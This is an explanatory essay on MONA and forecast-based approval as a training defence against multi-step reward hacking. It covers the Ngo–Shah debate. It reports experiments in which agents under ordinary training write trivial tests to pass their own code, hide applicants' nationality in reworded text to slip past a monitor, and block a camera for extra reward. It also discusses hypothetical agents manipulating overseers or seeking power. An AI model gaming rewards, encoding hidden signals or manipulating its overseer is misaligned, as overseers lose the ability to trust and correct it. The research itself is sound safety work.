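With the earlier forms of bias, the developer had to worry about how a judge's error spreads along the chain. An agent trained to score well with the judges also has a reason to cause such errors. If V_1 trains on J_2, it learns to give 6.2 to proposals with an easy benchmark, and the assistant receives that score as its reward before anyone runs a pilot. Waiting for the final judgment may not help, since the replication team might use the same benchmark. Waiting also gives the assistant more time to influence what the judges see.

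### Training the agent on a forecast

The developer has a fourth option besides next-stage targets, final judgments and mixtures of the two. When the agent takes an action, the overseer forecasts its consequences, and the developer trains the agent only on that forecast.

Christiano reached a similar position by considering very long delays. Nobody can train an agent by waiting 40 years to see what each action does, so he proposed that the reward reflect the overseer's expectations, combining a prediction of what will happen with a judgment of how good it would be. The overseer can look at an action's short-term effects first, but the agent's grasp of long-term effects is limited by the overseer's own.

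Such forecasts can be too noisy to show which of two similar actions is better. If two independent forecasts of Alice's happiness next year each have an error of one point, their difference has an error of about 1.4 points, which would hide the effect of one cup of coffee today. Christiano suggests asking the overseer to compare the two actions directly, in the hope that her error will depend on the small difference between them.

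Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the forecasting approach into a training method for language-model agents. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and V is the expected sum of later rewards. MONA maximizes

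r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because no later reward affects the current action. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer approves of their first steps.

The forecast r_A therefore serves as the value estimate V. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if r_A equals the value an optimal agent would get from the next state, MONA also produces an optimal agent. If r_A instead equals the value an expert would get from that state, the agent scores at least as well as the expert.

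In ordinary reinforcement learning, V is trained on rewards that the agent later receives, whether by the TD rule or the Monte Carlo rule, whereas in MONA the overseer supplies r_A without seeing what the agent's action leads to. In the benchmark example, she might forecast 4 for a proposal with the usual benchmark and 3.8 for one with an oddly easy benchmark. The pilot judge's 6.2 is never used to reward the choice of benchmark, so the assistant learns to use the usual one. The overseer doesn't have to realize that the easy benchmark would mislead anyone, as long as she doesn't prefer it.

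The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action. MONA addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in an undesired way through several steps that only work together. It doesn't stop the agent from using flattery in a single reply or searching for proposals that V_1 overrates.

Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Filan (2025) in an interview that each step should be as long as possible without letting the model cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't undo. For example, a developer might let an agent work on a research task for an hour before someone judges its approach, instead of judging the result after a day.

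### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. The methods differed only in whether later rewards could affect earlier actions.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's score depended mainly on the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, and that score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

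Suppose thorough tests score 0.90 and lead to code that passes 60% of them, while trivial tests score 0.85 and lead to code that passes all of them. These scores are invented, but the weights are real.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.085 |
| Reward for the code | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| What ordinary training compares | 0.69 | 1.085 |
| What MONA compares when the agent writes tests | 0.09 | 0.085 |

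In the experiment, the agent with ordinary training wrote correct but very simple tests, then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. It got high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent got lower rewards but did better on the separate tests.

The result may depend on a lucky feature of the grader. Lindner told Filan that the grader probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thinks this is probably the main reason the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests. If the grader had scored trivial and thorough tests equally, MONA training wouldn't have favoured either kind, and the agent's initial habits would have determined which it wrote. Lindner considers the imperfect grader a fair model of a person who can't fully evaluate the task but finds trivial tests strange.

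In the second setting, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

The agent with ordinary training made nearly perfect decisions while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide clues to the applicant's nationality in its rewriting, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 70%, roughly the best possible without using nationality, and the same change didn't affect its performance.

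The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent could earn a second reward by first blocking the camera with a box. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed to plan further ahead to perform well, but at some planning horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

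These experiments demonstrate the mechanism well, but they don't show how MONA would perform in practice. The two language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three settings to make reward hacking easy to see. In the programming task, they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. Lindner told Filan that they had hoped to include more realistic demonstrations but hadn't managed to.

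### How much the overseer can know about outcomes

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer makes her forecast. Farquhar and colleagues list six approaches, starting with the safest.

| Source of the approval | What the agent could exploit |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | Her mistakes about the current action |
| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The same, with less certainty about what follows |
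| She asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Tricks that the forecaster foresees but doesn't report |
| She finishes the task in a simulator and sees the result | Ways to nudge her into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Tricks that work in the simulator |
| She watches the real outcome and rewards the steps that led to it | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

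The researchers tested one of the riskier approaches in the loan task. The agent rewrote each application, a frozen model made a decision from the rewritten version, and the quality of that decision served as the approval for the rewrite. The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its text, and the frozen model used that information in its decisions. So freezing the decision model doesn't stop the agent from exploiting it.

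Liang and colleagues' chatbots gave better advice when the simulated customer saw an outcome before rating them. That seems to conflict with this result, but the two experiments concern different ways of misleading a judge. The shopping chatbots could inflate a customer's forecast by lying, which seeing the outcome exposed. The loan agent could improve the outcome itself by passing on forbidden information, so rewarding the outcome encouraged it to do that. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep the forecast and deal with single-step deception in other ways, such as giving the overseer more help.

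A little hindsight may be safe. In the discussion of a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, one reply recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action a computer-using agent takes, such as the page that opens after a click. This should prevent simple mistakes.

### The cost in performance

A MONA agent can't learn to value a plan for reasons that its overseer will never see. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move first looked like a blunder and later proved brilliant. They think MONA would have had difficulty producing it, because human experts would not have foreseen its value.

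Filan is less sure that this example shows a large loss in performance. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to see some sense in it after thinking about it. People can often recognize a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves. He proposes training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur, which would give a much better estimate of the loss than examples can.

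Forecasts are also expensive. Lindner thinks collecting approval will probably cost more than MONA saves in computation, although rewarding good first steps can make exploration more efficient. In early 2025, he and his co-authors advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They intended it for much more capable agents whose plans people couldn't reliably evaluate.

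### Ngo's objections and Shah's reply

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that this kind of training gives up too much for too little safety. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary overseer can wait to reward the agent until a useful reply arrives, but a forecasting overseer has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. To train a highly capable agent, she must foresee the mechanisms it should use, which may require her to be more intelligent than the agent.

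Ngo also showed that any approval function M(s, a) has an equivalent reward for ordinary training:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′ and γ is the discount factor. If an action has an approval of 6, the best next action has an approval of 5 and there is no discount, then R = 1. The later actions contribute 5, so the total is again 6. The same policies are therefore optimal under both methods, and an agent may need to reason about the distant future to do well under either. This equivalence holds only if the agent can't tamper with the training process.

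Ngo's most direct objection is that the agent could manipulate its overseer. Suppose a developer trains an agent to write bestselling novels one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book. If the agent plans to include pro-AI propaganda, her imagined version may include it too, and it may persuade her to reward the paragraph that leads to it. She could avoid this by imagining the book in less detail, but Ngo doubts that an agent could learn to do anything very difficult from vague forecasts. An overseer training an agent to build a rocket, for instance, may have to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need.

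Rohin Shah, later MONA's senior author, agreed that myopic training needn't produce an agent that thinks only about the short term, and that forecasting is a serious handicap when people can specify the right reward. But he argued that people usually can't, and that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval probably won't. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points, which a person judging each action wouldn't have approved of.

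Ngo answered that this works only when people already know what the agent should do. An overseer who approves of actions because she expects them to lead to more berries will also approve of gaining power, if that leads to more berries. Shah thought the overseer would disapprove when she saw the agent trying to take over the world. They concluded that they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge actions without estimating the consequences. Shah thought they often can, especially if AI assistance makes the overseer more capable than the agent. He accepted that an overseer training a more capable agent would probably have to focus on consequences.

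When Filan raised the novel example, Lindner conceded that the manipulative plan could be optimal under MONA. He thinks training is much less likely to find it, because the first steps get no reward for making later manipulation possible. Filan pointed out that the danger is greatest when the overseer foresees that a plan will succeed but not that it will use bad means. Lindner agreed, but thought this combination unlikely when a person simply thinks the plan through.

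The loan experiment supports part of each side's argument. The hidden signals came back when approval was based on a predicted decision, much as Ngo would expect, but not when it was based on a crude check for mentions of nationality. The agent still made reasonable decisions under the crude check, but this took little foresight, because it could copy the relevant facts into its rewriting. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether crude approval could teach an agent to build a rocket.

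### Updating the forecasts between rounds

An overseer who never learns from outcomes will keep making the same mistakes, and an agent trained on her forecasts will find them. A developer might therefore keep V_1 fixed while the agent trains, then use the later judgments to improve it before the next round.

This can bring the original problem back one round later. Suppose V_1 gives 4 to proposals with the usual benchmark and 3.8 to those with an easy one, and 5% of the assistant's proposals still use an easy one. The pilots for that 5% earn an average score of 6.2. If the developer retrains V_1 on those scores, V_1 will give 6.2 to proposals with easy benchmarks in the next round, and the assistant will learn to choose easy benchmarks.

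MONA's theory suggests the same result. When r_A equals the value of the agent's current policy, one round of MONA is one step of policy improvement. Repeating that step with updated values is policy iteration, a standard form of reinforcement learning that can eventually find the same reward hacks as ordinary training. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) also warns that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on achieved outcomes, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

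Training the judge on results can also make it too compliant. Another reply to the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues describes a setup in which a trusted but weaker model decides whether to follow a stronger model's advice. If developers train the weaker model to succeed at the task, it learns to accept whatever the stronger one suggests, so it no longer restrains that model.

The updates are safer if they come from evidence the agent couldn't influence. The laboratory could choose proposals at random and have an independent team select the benchmark and test the methods. Proposals with easy benchmarks would then average 4 like the others, so the updates wouldn't train V_1 to rate them higher. The tests would also expose ordinary overrating.

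Independent tests still leave some risk, since the assistant may learn to propose methods that do well on any test people are likely to choose. The overseer could also examine which kinds of proposals gained most from an update, and accept only the changes she can explain. That would preserve more of MONA's protection, but she would reject some real improvements she didn't understand. MONA's main experiments didn't retrain the approval on outcomes, so they don't show how much of this checking would be enough.
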